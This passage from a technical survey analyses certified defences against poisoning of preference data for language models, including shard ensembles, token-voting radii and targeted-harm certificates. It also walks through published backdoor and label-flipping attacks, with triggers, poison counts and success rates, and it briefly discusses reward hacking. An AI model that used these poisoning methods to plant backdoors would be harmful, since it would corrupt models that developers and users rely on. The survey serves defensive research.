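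In Freeway, training with noise guaranteed at least half the original reward with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The gap is much smaller in absolute terms because the dataset used for it had only 976 trajectories. If each percentage refers to its own dataset, the counts are about 70 poisoned trajectories and 10 for COPA. The noise reduced the average Freeway score from 20.1 to between 16.0 and 16.9 with the same algorithm.

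Unlike a voting certificate, a differential privacy guarantee for a reward model would extend to any policy trained on it, provided the policy's training didn't use the preference data in any other way.

### Ordinary reward ensembles

Many developers know reward ensembles as a remedy for reward hacking, also called overoptimization, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model so that its score keeps rising while its responses get worse. The members of an ordinary ensemble, unlike those of a partitioned ensemble, all train on the same comparisons. One poisoned pair can therefore corrupt every member, so the vote has no certificate against poisoning.

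Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed. They considered giving each model less data but rejected this because it makes the models less accurate. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgment to label the comparisons and grade the final policies. In some experiments, they made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate human disagreement.

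With these noisy labels, best-of-$n$ sampling with an ensemble improved the final grade by up to about 75% over a typical single reward model. Averaging the ensemble's rewards still allowed some overoptimization, while taking the minimum or penalizing variance prevented it. With PPO, these last two methods reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to do the same, which made the policy noticeably worse.

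Resistance to random label errors doesn't imply resistance to poisoning. Random errors bias a model in many directions and partly cancel out, while an attacker can make every false label push toward the same bias. All five models would then learn that bias, leaving little disagreement for the variance penalty to detect.

Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar problem without any attacker. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning runs from each. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both generally beat single models. But every member still mistakenly rewarded some of the same habits, so combining their scores didn't help. When the policy was trained for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although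 only about 8% of the responses in the preference data had that format. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained for quality. When it was trained for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers.

Members trained on separate parts of the preference data would learn different things from annotators, but they would normally still share a starting model. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment with two reward models trained on separate halves of a preference dataset. One guided the policy's training, and the other only measured its progress. As the policy moved away from its starting point, a gap opened between the two models' scores. Both models came from the same pretraining data, so the gap may have understated the amount of reward hacking. Mistakes from pretraining could still lead every member to vote for a bad response.

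### How far existing guarantees reach

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a certificate for the whole process of training reward models on disjoint shards, combining their scores and training one policy on the result. Several papers cover parts of this process or prove related results.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) applies a poisoning certificate to reward learning, the first stage of RLHF. The reward model is a linear function of features from BERT, an older language model, and is trained on ratings of individual responses in the HelpSteer dataset. It is much simpler than the reward models developers now use.

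Ono and colleagues work on the policy stage. Their method calculates a "certified" radius for each response, which measures how far the reward model's final layer could change before training would start discouraging a response it had encouraged, or the reverse. Training gives less weight to responses with a small radius. This reduces reward hacking, but it gives no guarantee against poisoning without a limit on how far poisoned comparisons can move the reward model's parameters.

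The closest result for the full process is the guarantee for the median method of Kleine Buening and colleagues. It covers the final policy, but it limits only what a labeler can gain by lying, not the damage a saboteur can do.

A developer who wants a voting certificate for a language model's own output can instead follow COPA and let separately trained policies vote. Ghitu and Wicker do this for text, where the policies vote on one token at a time and choose from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens rather than the few actions available in a game.

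## Voting on tokens and phrases: certificates for generated text

Ghitu and Wicker split the preference data into shards and use DPO to fine-tune a copy of the same language model on each shard. To answer a prompt, each fine-tuned model votes for the next token. The ensemble adds the winning token to the response, and all the models continue from that text, including those that voted for a different token. As in COPA, a corrupted shard controls only one vote at each step.

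### From one token to an opening

DPA's theorem covers one vote, but in text each vote depends on the words before it. Suppose the ensemble's answer to the wool-rug question begins "Dab the stain with cold water". After "Dab the stain with cold", all 20 models may vote for "water", which gives that token a radius of 9 under Ghitu and Wicker's tie rule. But if "Dab" beat "Pour" by only 11 votes to 9, one or two poisoned pairs could make the answer start with "Pour". The models would then never vote on what follows "Dab the stain with cold", so the radius for "water" would not protect the answer.

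Treating the complete response as a single label would remove this dependence, but there are about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token responses, so 20 models would almost never write the same one. Typically, each of the 20 answers would get one vote, and the radius would be 0.

Ghitu and Wicker instead certify the opening of a response, one token at a time. Let $\rho_i$ be the radius of token $i$, computed from the votes that the models cast after the ensemble's own first $i-1$ tokens. The first $L$ tokens are then safe against any budget up to

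$$\rho_{1:L}=\min_{1\le i\le L}\rho_i$$

To see why, suppose the attacker's budget is no larger than the smallest of these radii. Only the prompt comes before the first token, so DPA's theorem guarantees that token. The poisoned and clean ensembles therefore vote on the second token given the same text, and the theorem applies again. The argument repeats up to token $L$. A corrupted model stays corrupted throughout the response, so the attacker doesn't need a new budget for each token, and the radii can't be added together. A single vote of 11 to 9 ends the guarantee for every later token.

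### Stability and validity

Some texts should not change at all. Ghitu and Wicker give the example of a laboratory instruction to add 2.3 g of copper sulfate and heat the solution to 60°C, where one different digit could matter. They use the term "stability" to mean that no attack within the budget changes the text.

For most answers, stability is stricter than necessary. Cleaning advice that starts with "To" is no worse than advice that starts with "You", but the change breaks stability at the first token. The developer cares more about whether an attacker can make the assistant recommend mixing bleach with ammonia, which produces toxic gas. Validity means that no attack within the budget makes the model generate a specified harmful text. For a harmful text $t_1,t_2,\dots,t_T$, the condition at token $i$ is

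$$f_{\tilde D}(x,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\neq t_i \quad\text{for every } \tilde D\in\mathcal{B}_r(D)$$

Here $f$ takes the prompt and the harmful text so far, as if the attack had succeeded up to that point, and returns the ensemble's next token.

### How many votes a harmful token needs

DPA's radius measures how easily any rival can overtake the winner. Ghitu and Wicker's Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA) counts how many models an attacker must corrupt to make one particular token win.

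Suppose 20 models vote on how to continue "Dab the stain with". Ten vote for "water", nine for "detergent" and one for "bleach", and bleach loses ties. Changing one water vote to detergent makes detergent win 10 to 9, so the stability radius is 0. Neither answer harms the rug, though. Six changes can give bleach seven votes, but water and detergent share the other 13, so at least one of them has seven or more and bleach still loses. A seventh change gives bleach eight votes and leaves 12, which the attacker can split six and six, so bleach wins. The validity radius is therefore 6.

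The same count works for any vote. Let the target have $v$ votes and each other token $c$ have $n_c$. After $r$ changes, the target has at most $v+r$ votes, so every rival must be down to $v+r-1$ or fewer. The attack can succeed only if the votes above that level number no more than $r$:

$$\sum_{c\neq t}\max\big(0,\;n_c-(v+r-1)\big)\le r$$

In the example, the left side is $4+3=7$ for six changes and $3+2=5$ for seven. The validity radius is one less than the smallest $r$ that satisfies the inequality. (Ghitu and Wicker define a radius as the smallest number of changes that succeeds, so by their definition the two radii here are 1 and 7.)

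TPA finds this number by following the attacker's best strategy. The attacker takes votes from the leading token until it ties with the runner-up, then from both until they tie with the third, and so on, giving every vote to the target. This reasoning is sound, but the printed pseudocode has two errors. It counts the target's existing votes as votes the attacker has to supply, and it rounds down where it should round up. It returns the right answer, 7, for the 10–9–1 vote only because these errors cancel. If water had 11 votes and bleach had 9, two changes would make bleach win, but the printed formula gives 10. When the target starts with no votes, the formula errs only on the safe side.

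TPA's gain over DPA comes entirely from votes split among harmless tokens. If only two tokens receive votes, the runner-up is the target, and the two methods give the same certificate. A reward model that votes on pairs has only two options, so TPA can't improve its certificate.

Ghitu and Wicker certify a longer harmful text by taking the smallest validity radius along it, as they do for stability. This is very cautious, because an attacker who wants to produce the exact text has to win every vote in it with the same corrupted models. Blocking a single token prevents that, so the largest radius along the text would be enough. The smallest radius also guarantees that the ensemble won't continue the harmful text when the first part of it is already there.

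Each certificate covers only one wording. A certificate against "mix bleach with ammonia" doesn't cover "combine ammonia and bleach". A developer can certify a list of texts by taking the lowest radius among them, but no list contains every way to phrase the advice. Ghitu and Wicker pay special attention to the first token because some jailbreaks work by turning "Sorry, I cannot help" into "Sure, I can help". But an attacker who can't make the model begin with "Sure" may still make it begin with "Of course".

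### Voting on phrases

Voting on every token is slow, because all the models must finish one token before any of them can start the next. Ghitu and Wicker instead let each model write several tokens alone, then have the models vote on the phrase. Each possible phrase counts as a label, so the theorems for single tokens apply unchanged. With five-token phrases, checking a response's validity takes a fifth as many rounds.

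The drawback of voting on phrases is that votes split among different wordings. After a vote on a single token, all the models continue from the same text, including those that chose a different token. A model writing five tokens alone can write "Gently dab the wool with" instead of "Dab the stain with cold" and still be giving the same advice. Split votes weaken validity as well as stability. If 20 models write 20 different phrases, a harmful phrase with no votes can win if just two models switch to it.

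### One attack on many prompts

Ghitu and Wicker also adapt Chen and colleagues' collective certificate to text. In their example, a user receives the bleach-and-ammonia advice and asks "Are you sure?" The attack succeeds only if the poisoned ensemble repeats the advice, and the attacker has to win both votes with the same corrupted models.

No single choice of models to poison works equally well against every prompt, so more answers survive than the pointwise certificates suggest. But this higher count describes the set of prompts as a whole. An attacker targeting one prompt can still use the entire budget on it, so only the pointwise radius applies to that prompt.

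### What the experiment on preference data certified

The main experiment split HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, into 20 shards. The starting models were three small open models, OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B. The table gives the share of test prompts whose first token had a stability certificate, and the average number of tokens in the certified opening. "Run-off" is Rezaei and colleagues' second round between the two leading tokens.

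| Measure | Vote | OLMo-1B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen1.5-4B |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First token, 1 change | plain | 94.6% | 86.3% | 91.8% |
| First token, 1 change | run-off | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| First token, 9 changes | plain | 45.5% | 9.6% | 22.5% |
| First token, 9 changes | run-off | 62.0% | 42.4% | 53.9% |
| Stable opening, 1 change | plain | 6.1 tokens | 5.8 tokens | 6.3 tokens |
| Stable opening, 1 change | run-off | 8.1 tokens | 8.3 tokens | 8.0 tokens |

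Under Ghitu and Wicker's condition, withstanding nine changes requires a lead of at least 19 votes, which 20 models can reach only if they all agree. The plain-vote figures for nine changes are therefore the shares of prompts on which all 20 models chose the same first token.

Gemma's jump from 9.6% to 42.4% is hard to explain, and the run-off figure may be too high. If two models pick the same rival token, an attacker who corrupts nine others can give it 11 votes, enough to win a run-off. So the run-off can certify nine changes only when the models that vote against the winner all pick different tokens. The winner also needs at least 14 votes, or the attacker can push it out of the first round. The plain vote already certifies seven changes whenever the winner has at least 16 votes and the other models all pick different tokens, but it certified seven changes for only 26.8% of the prompts.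 For the remaining 15.6%, five or six of Gemma's 20 models would have to vote against the winner, each with a different first token, which seems unlikely.

For validity, Ghitu and Wicker used the helpful but potentially unsafe response in each HH-RLHF pair as the text to avoid. The next table gives the share of prompts on which the attacker could not induce that text's first token, and the validity horizon, which they describe as the average length before an attacker can induce the harmful text.

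| Model | First token blocked, 5 changes | 7 changes | 9 changes | Horizon, 1 change | Horizon, 9 changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo-1B | 99.1% | 82.6% | 54.8% | 20.8 tokens | 9.2 tokens |
| Gemma2-2B | 98.5% | 65.6% | 26.2% | 20.5 tokens | 8.2 tokens |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 95.6% | 72.6% | 38.6% | 25.4 tokens | 8.6 tokens |

Counting only the harmful token helps most at medium budgets. At five changes, the plain vote certified the stability of Gemma's first token on 45.2% of prompts, while TPA certified its validity on 98.5%. At nine changes, the attacker controls nearly half the votes, enough to make even a target with no votes win unless the ensemble is almost unanimous.

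The printed definition of the horizon takes the last position at which the harmful token can't win. The first position at which it can win may come much earlier, because a language model that has just read most of a sentence will often supply the next word even without poisoning. An average of 20 consecutive tokens that the ensemble would never produce would be surprising, so the reported horizons probably don't describe unbroken runs.

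The collective certificate reported much higher figures. At nine changes, in batches of 100 prompts, it guaranteed the validity of the first token on 99.0% of prompts for OLMo, 95.5% for Gemma and 92.6% for Qwen. These numbers conflict with the pointwise ones. TPA could not certify Gemma's first token against seven changes on 34.4% of prompts. In a typical vote of this kind, the safe token gets 13 votes, the harmful token gets none, and the other seven are scattered. An attacker who controls nine models succeeds if at least five of them are among the 13 that voted for the safe token, which is true of 90% of all possible sets of nine. If the votes on all these prompts looked like this, some single set would break about 90% of them, or 31% of all prompts, but the collective figure for Gemma allows at most 4.5%.

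A misprint in the optimization program may be the cause. According to the proof, the attacker gains nothing by corrupting models that already vote for the harmful token. Under the printed condition, however, the attacker can corrupt only those models, which leaves almost no way to attack. The program for stability contains the same reversal, but its reported gains were modest, so the code may differ from the printed version. Until someone recomputes the optimization program's results, the pointwise figures are safer to rely on.

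If an edited pair counts as two changes, a budget of nine covers only four edits. The certificates are also worst-case bounds. When an actual attack poisoned a tenth of the data, far more than any certified budget, the same kind of ensemble kept the attack's success rate below 6%.

### Tool calls and the radius of 249

Ghitu and Wicker's largest radii come from a different task, in which an AI agent has to call the right external tool for a request through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between models and software. They split 50,000 examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on each. This was supervised training on correct calls, so the result doesn't show how an ensemble trained on preferences would perform.

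The median radius was 249, or 0.5% of the training set. That is the maximum for 500 models under the strict tie rule, so the models must have been unanimous on at least half of the test requests. When Ghitu and Wicker trained only the last three layers of each model, the median fell to 163.

They present these radii as validity certificates, but they count a call to any other tool as harmful. The runner-up is therefore always one of the targets, and the smallest radius over all targets equals DPA's. The experiment shows that a vote of 500 models is feasible and can be very stable, but it doesn't test TPA's advantage over DPA.

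The training data also can't explain all of this agreement. A shard of 100 examples can include at most 100 of the 150 tools, so the tools each base model chose from included some it had never seen in training. The only other things the models had in common were the prompt and the starting model, and the certificate takes both as given. The certificate also applies equally to the third of calls in which the ensemble chose the wrong tool.

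### Sampling and the need for determinism

Levine and Feizi prove their theorem for a fixed, deterministic base model. Language models usually sample their tokens at random, and the temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, a model always picks its most probable token. Ghitu and Wicker sampled at a temperature of 0.25 for stability and 0.15 for validity.

If each run drew new random numbers, even two runs of the clean ensemble could produce different texts, and stability would be meaningless. The remedy is to fix the random numbers in advance, separately for each model and each position in the response. A model's vote then depends only on its shard, the text so far and numbers that the attacker can't influence, so the theorem applies. It guarantees that a clean ensemble using the same random numbers would have written the same certified tokens. Different random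 numbers give different votes and possibly a different radius.

Sampling also takes votes away from the leading token. Suppose all 20 models assign "water" a 60% chance and "detergent" 40%. If they sample independently at temperature 1, the expected vote is 12 to 8, with a radius of 1. At 0.25 it is about 17 to 3, with a radius of 6, and at 0.15 about 19 to 1, with a radius of 8. At temperature 0, the vote is unanimous and the radius is 9. Some of the difference between the stability and validity results may therefore come from their different temperatures.

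Shared random numbers avoid this loss without making the text less varied. Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Hot PATE*, developed the technique for privacy, where a vote among models trained on disjoint data keeps any single record from having much influence. For each token $j$ in the vocabulary, the ensemble draws one random number $u_j$ from an exponential distribution, and every model uses the same draws. Model $i$, which gives token $j$ the probability $p^{(i)}_j$, votes for

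$$\arg\max_j \frac{p^{(i)}_j}{u_j}$$

Each model still chooses each token with the probability it assigns to that token. But models with identical probabilities now always make the same choice, so all 20 would vote for water 60% of the time and for detergent the other 40%. When two models' probabilities differ by a total variation distance of 0.1 (a tenth of the probability lies on different tokens), they agree about 82% of the time. Each model votes without using the others' probabilities, so a corrupted shard still controls only one vote. The method appears to fit Ghitu and Wicker's certificates well, though they didn't use it.

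Fixing the random numbers does not make a model's output repeatable if the arithmetic varies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial language models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. The main reason, in a passage Willison (2025) quotes, is that the number of requests a server processes together changes with demand. This slightly alters the computed probabilities, which may change the model's choice when two tokens are almost tied. In an ensemble, several votes could then change without an attack, and the certificate does not account for that.

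Software can prevent it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving system whose calculations give the same result regardless of how many requests it handles at once. The system also accepts a separate random seed for each request, which makes sampling repeatable above temperature 0. Responses took about 34% longer on average. A developer who wants the certificate to hold exactly needs a system like this for every base model, along with repeatable training.

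### What eight certified tokens are worth

If a certificate covers only the first eight or so tokens of an answer, such as "Blot the stain, then dab it with", an attacker can still decide whether the next word is "detergent" or "bleach". The eight-token average is for a single poisoned pair. With five changes, the certified opening shrinks to between 3.2 and 4.5 tokens, even with a run-off, and with nine it shrinks to about one.

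A certificate for the first eight tokens is more useful when the response is a refusal. "I'm sorry, but I can't help" fits into eight tokens, and a model that has written those words usually goes on refusing. But an attacker could train it to add "but here is how it works" after the apology, and the certificate for the opening doesn't rule that out.

Ghitu and Wicker's experimental setup may have made the openings look shorter than they need to be. They explain that phrase voting saves no computing for stability because each model writes its answer only once and the software stores it. When the votes come from stored answers rather than a shared text, a model that began with "Pour" keeps following its own sentence instead of continuing from the winning "Dab", so agreement drops quickly after the first disagreement. The certificate is still valid, because each shard has one vote at each position,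 but the winning tokens may not form a sentence. If the main stability figures came from stored answers, models that continued from the winning text might agree for longer.

Radii grew again later in the response. Ghitu and Wicker tested voting on five-token phrases with OLMo and Gemma. The first two phrases had about the same guarantees as in the main experiment, but the next three were much more stable. They read the answers and found that the models tended to write a stock sentence, such as "I am sorry, I can't help you with that information", or to give no answer, which also produces a constant sequence. They add that small shards strengthen this tendency and that the validity radii grew for a similar reason.

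Stock refusals are the main explanation offered for the larger radii, although the published curves don't separate refusals from real answers. Almost any language model can complete "I am sorry, I can't help you", so agreement on the next words is little evidence of what the base models learned from their shards. An ensemble that refused every request in the same words would have the best possible radii but be useless. The weakest vote limits the guarantee for the whole response, so the later radii don't strengthen it. If the first phrase withstands two changes and the fourth withstands nine, an attacker with three changes can replace the first phrase, and the models never reach the original fourth phrase.

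### When the poison comes from one source

Ghitu and Wicker measure their budget in training examples. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, object that such a budget misses the case where one supplier corrupts everything it delivers. Their method trains one model per supplier and combines the models' probabilities, rather than their votes, at every token.

In the simplest version, a token's score is the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, and the scores are then rescaled to sum to one. Before rescaling, no supplier can raise a token's score above the probability an honest model gives it. But a supplier that controls its model completely can give every token except "bleach" a probability of zero. Then "bleach" is the only token with a score above zero, and rescaling raises its probability to 100%, even if an honest model gives it only 0.1%.

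A variant compares each model's token probabilities with the starting model's. If all the models moved a token's probability in the same direction, it applies the smallest of those changes. Otherwise it keeps the starting model's value. A malicious supplier can then cancel what the others taught but, apart from the effects of rescaling, can't add a behavior of its own. In safety training, canceling may be enough for an attacker, because it restores a starting model that hasn't yet learned to refuse.

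Narang and colleagues offer no certificate, and their last step, training a single new model on the combined output, would void any voting guarantee. But answering their objection doesn't require a new theorem, because a developer can put all of a supplier's data in one shard, just as with annotators. It is unclear how often models trained on different suppliers' data would agree on the next word.

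## Backdoor attacks on preference data, and what the ensemble does to them

With 20 shards, the certificates for generated text cover at most nine changes to the preference data. Most published attacks on language models use hundreds or thousands of poisoned pairs, so an ensemble of this size cannot guarantee resistance to them, though it may still resist them in practice. In what appears to be the only direct test, the attacker poisoned a tenth of a preference dataset and mostly failed, but it is unclear how much splitting the data contributed to that result.

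### How many poisoned pairs an attack needs

Rando and Tramèr planted their secret trigger word in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which has about 42,500 comparisons. After they poisoned 212 of these (0.5%), the reward model ranked the safer response higher only 44% of the time when the trigger was present, down from 75%. Poisoning 4% lowered this to about 30%, and going beyond 5% made little further difference. The attack worked with every trigger they tried, and poisoning the most harmful conversations worked about as well as poisoning random ones.

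Backdooring a chat model through its reward model took about ten times as much poison as backdooring the reward model alone. The backdoor survived PPO only when the attacker had mislabeled around 5% of the comparisons, or some 2,100 pairs. The attacker can neither write nor label the responses used in PPO. Less poison was enough when the models trained for more epochs or the attacker targeted a single topic, such as murder. Rando and Tramèr also left the poisoned examples in the supervised fine-tuning data. They say the attack works without this, but an attacker who can reach only the comparisons may need to poison more than 5% of them.

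DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so an attack doesn't have to work through a separate reward model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Pathmanathan and colleagues in which poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data made DPO models behave harmfully. Simple anomaly detection didn't stop the attack.

Other attacks on DPO have succeeded less often with far more poison. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% of the HH-RLHF pairs gave an attack success rate of 30% for a Pythia model and only 7% for a Qwen model. Yet both models learned the poisoned preference almost perfectly. Pythia gave the attacker's preferred response a higher probability than the other one in 6.5% of cases before DPO and 98.7% afterwards. For Qwen, the figure rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. This is possibly because DPO trains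 the model on the difference between how likely it is to write each of two responses. The model can widen that difference by making the rejected response less likely, without becoming likely to write the preferred one.

A vote on which of two given responses is better depends on the preference that these models learned so well. Poison that rarely shows up in generated text might therefore still decide most pairwise votes, so a good result for an ensemble that generates text may not carry over to an ensemble of reward models.

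Some attackers target reward models by carefully choosing which labels to flip. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on about 102,000 comparisons, mostly about safety. They used the model's internal features to find the pairs that did most to teach it to prefer safe responses, then flipped those labels and trained a new model. Flipping 0.5% of the labels, about 510, lowered the score on a safety benchmark from 92.3 to 83.1. When they flipped ten times as many at random, the score was 92.8. Even with 5% of the labels flipped, the targeted attack didn't lower the score on ordinary chat. The attack used no trigger, so a developer who ran a safety test would notice the damage.

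Wu and colleagues' label-flipping attack on reward models needed even less, reaching 100% success with 0.3% of the data in its most extreme case. Attackers may also have aims unrelated to safety. According to *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), *RLHFPoison* (2024) made a model's answers much longer when the trigger appeared, which would make the model more expensive to run.

Yang and colleagues treat the choice of flips as a mathematical problem. They study a simplified form of DPO that only learns weights for a fixed set of features $\psi$. In this model, flipping comparison $i$ shifts the gradient of the training loss by the same amount whatever the current weights are:

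$$\Delta g_i = o_i\,\beta\,\big(\psi(x,y)-\psi(x,y')\big)$$

Here $o_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which response the annotator preferred. The attacker has to find a set of flips whose shifts add up to the shift that produces the desired policy. Yang and colleagues tested their algorithms on real comparisons. They constructed each attack goal so that a known set of flips could achieve it, either seven flips among 50 pairs or ten among 401. With 50 pairs, the algorithms found all seven flips. The resulting policy was about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the attacker's target. The test shows that an attacker can find a small set of flips when one exists, but it doesn't measure how often one exists.

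The attack that researchers have tried against a partitioned ensemble comes from *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024). The attacker wants a model to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever the prompt ends with "What do you think?", so they add that question to some prompts and rewrite the preferred responses to include the target. Following *Best-of-Venom*, Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF, or roughly 4,800 of its about 161,000 training comparisons.

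Attack success here means the increase in how often the model mentions the target, compared with a model trained on clean data. Averaged over the four targets, it ranged from 0.7% to 82% across 22 models trained with DPO. Bigger models weren't consistently safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average was 8% for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters), 78% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54% for the 32-billion one.

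### Why the number of poisoned examples matters more than the share

Researchers usually state an attacker's budget as a share of the data, while certificates are stated as a number of changes. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number is the better measure. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, inserting documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

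Supervised fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Teaching GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, had a much larger effect than dataset size. Raising it 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

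Neither experiment used preference data, and some other evidence conflicts with their results. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), an attacker had to poison 3% of the fine-tuning dataset for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, at least 5% for the 13-billion version and at least 10% for the 30-billion one. That backdoor used several trigger phrases in different parts of the prompt, so it may have been harder to learn.

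There is also a theoretical result that seems to point the other way. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that an attacker who inserts pairs to mislead preference training needs a number proportional to the size of the dataset. Their own model suggests why this need not apply to backdoors. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss at the weights the attacker wants. The flips have to cancel it, and each flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$, so the attacker needs at least

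$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips. The clean loss adds up the losses on all the honest comparisons. If those comparisons conflict with the attacker's goal, doubling the dataset roughly doubles $g^\dagger$ and the number of flips. But honest comparisons rarely contain the trigger, so they do little to oppose what the model learns about it. An attacker who inserts triggered pairs may then need only enough of them to teach the behavior, however large the rest of the dataset is.

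If the number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, defenders with a lot of data would benefit. The earlier limit of 50 items per shard assumed that the attacker controls 1% of the dataset, whatever its size. If the attacker instead inserts 90 examples, a certificate has to cover 90 changes, which takes 181 base models that all agree. With 10,000 comparisons, each of the 181 shards would hold only about 55, but with a million, each would hold about 5,500. Covering 250 insertions would take 501 base models. The certificate would still fail against an attacker who inserted more examples than the attack needed.

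With twenty shards, the theorem can guarantee resistance to at most nine changes, far fewer than 90, but the ensemble's actual resistance should be higher. Suppose each base model also takes 50 poisoned examples to corrupt. An attacker who could direct examples to chosen shards would need 500 to control ten votes. If the hash scattered the examples evenly, the attacker would need about 1,000.

### One attack on 20 shards

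Ghitu and Wicker repeated the *PoisonBench* attack with about 10% of HH-RLHF poisoned. If they used the whole training set, they poisoned about 16,000 pairs, or roughly 800 in each of the 20 shards. With no clean shards left, the certificates don't apply. They compared an ensemble that votes on each token with a single model trained on all the data.

The table gives their attack success rates at a temperature of 0.8. The last column gives Fu and colleagues' results for single models with 3% of the data poisoned.

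| Model | Target | One model, 10% poisoned | 20 shards, 10% poisoned | Fu and colleagues: one model, 3% poisoned |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo-1B | Tesla | 48.9% | 5.73% | 0.83% |
| OLMo-1B | Trump | 47.0% | 1.86% | 2.06% |
| OLMo-1B | Starbucks | 37.1% | 2.97% | 0.44% |
| OLMo-1B | Immigration | 15.7% | 0.00% | 35.64% |
| Gemma2-2B | Tesla | 13.3% | 1.11% | 1.50% |
| Gemma2-2B | Trump | 5.87% | 1.56% | 1.78% |
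| Gemma2-2B | Starbucks | 8.40% | 0.89% | 25.30% |
| Gemma2-2B | Immigration | 3.34% | 0.44% | 13.93% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Tesla | 31.1% | 1.93% | 58.92% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Trump | 32.3% | 1.48% | 7.34% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Starbucks | 11.9% | 0.22% | 32.80% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Immigration | 40.5% | 2.90% | 48.14% |

The ensemble did better in every case, and the average rate fell from 24.6% for single models to 1.8% for ensembles. At a temperature of 0.25, the single models' rates ranged from 1.3% to 35.7% and the ensembles' from 0% to 3.7%. Ghitu and Wicker describe the improvement as a drop from 40–48% to below 6%, but only three of their 24 single-model results were that high. Gemma resisted the attack fairly well even without an ensemble.

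The poison seems to have left the OLMo ensemble with a slight general tendency to mention Tesla, with or without the trigger. With the trigger, the ensemble mentioned Tesla 5.7 percentage points more often than a clean model. Without it, the rate differed from the clean model's by 6.4 points, presumably also an increase, since a clean model would seldom mention Tesla. The single OLMo model had a real backdoor, with differences of 48.9 points with the trigger and 26.1 without it.

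The single-model results are hard to reconcile with *PoisonBench*. With more than three times as much poison as in *PoisonBench*, OLMo's rate for Tesla was almost 60 times as high, but its rate for immigration was less than half as high. Gemma's and Qwen's averages were both lower. Differences in training or testing can evidently change these rates by tens of percentage points. Ghitu and Wicker's single models and base models also differed in how long they trained, so comparisons between them call for caution.

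### Poisoning overfitting

If 10% of a dataset is poisoned, splitting it leaves each shard with 10% poison too. Splitting would therefore not help much against a large attack if the effect of poison depended only on its share of the data. Wang and Feizi argue that splitting helps because the same share often works less well in a smaller dataset, which they call poisoning overfitting. A model that sees only a few poisoned examples may memorize them without learning a rule that it applies to new inputs.

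They measured this in their black-square experiment on photos from the ImageNet dataset. The table gives the attack success rates for the 16-pixel-wide square. Every attack in the table makes more than the eight changes that 16 shards can certify.

| Poisoned images | Average per shard | One model | 16 shards |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32 | 2 | 70.27% | 22.51% |
| 64 | 4 | 85.22% | 56.71% |
| 128 | 8 | 95.04% | 83.50% |
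| 384 | 24 | 98.27% | 97.25% |
| 1,281 | 80 | 99.49% | 99.00% |

Splitting the data helped a great deal against 32 poisoned images but hardly at all against 1,281, which left about 80 in each of the 16 shards, more than enough to teach a base model such an obvious trigger. To match the 70% success that 32 images achieved against a single model, the attacker needed between 64 and 128, far fewer than 16 times as many. It also helps the attacker that each base model has fewer honest images to learn from, and that once most base models respond to the trigger, they outvote the rest.

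The one-pixel square was much harder to learn, so the protection lasted longer. With 3,843 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 80.89% of the time against a single model and 2.13% against 16 shards, which had about 240 poisoned images each. Against three shards with about 1,281 each, it succeeded 75.04% of the time, close to the 67.36% that 1,281 poisoned images achieved against a single model trained on the full dataset. Here, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of poisoned examples in each model's training data mattered more than their share of it.

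Poisoning overfitting could explain the result on preference data only if 800 poisoned pairs are too few to corrupt a base model. Eight hundred is more than three times the 212 pairs that damaged Rando and Tramèr's reward models, and about nine times the most that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to learn its German backdoor. But those attacks used other kinds of training. With DPO, about 4,800 pairs gave average success rates of only 10% to 37% for the three models in *PoisonBench*, so 800 could plausibly achieve little. Ghitu and Wicker's experiment can't confirm this, because it changed other things besides the amount of poison.

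### Short training and the effect of voting

Ghitu and Wicker trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each base model for only 250, so that the whole ensemble would use the same amount of computing as the single model. Each model also went through its data the same number of times, about two and a half for OLMo, but each base model had a twentieth as many steps in which to move away from the starting model.

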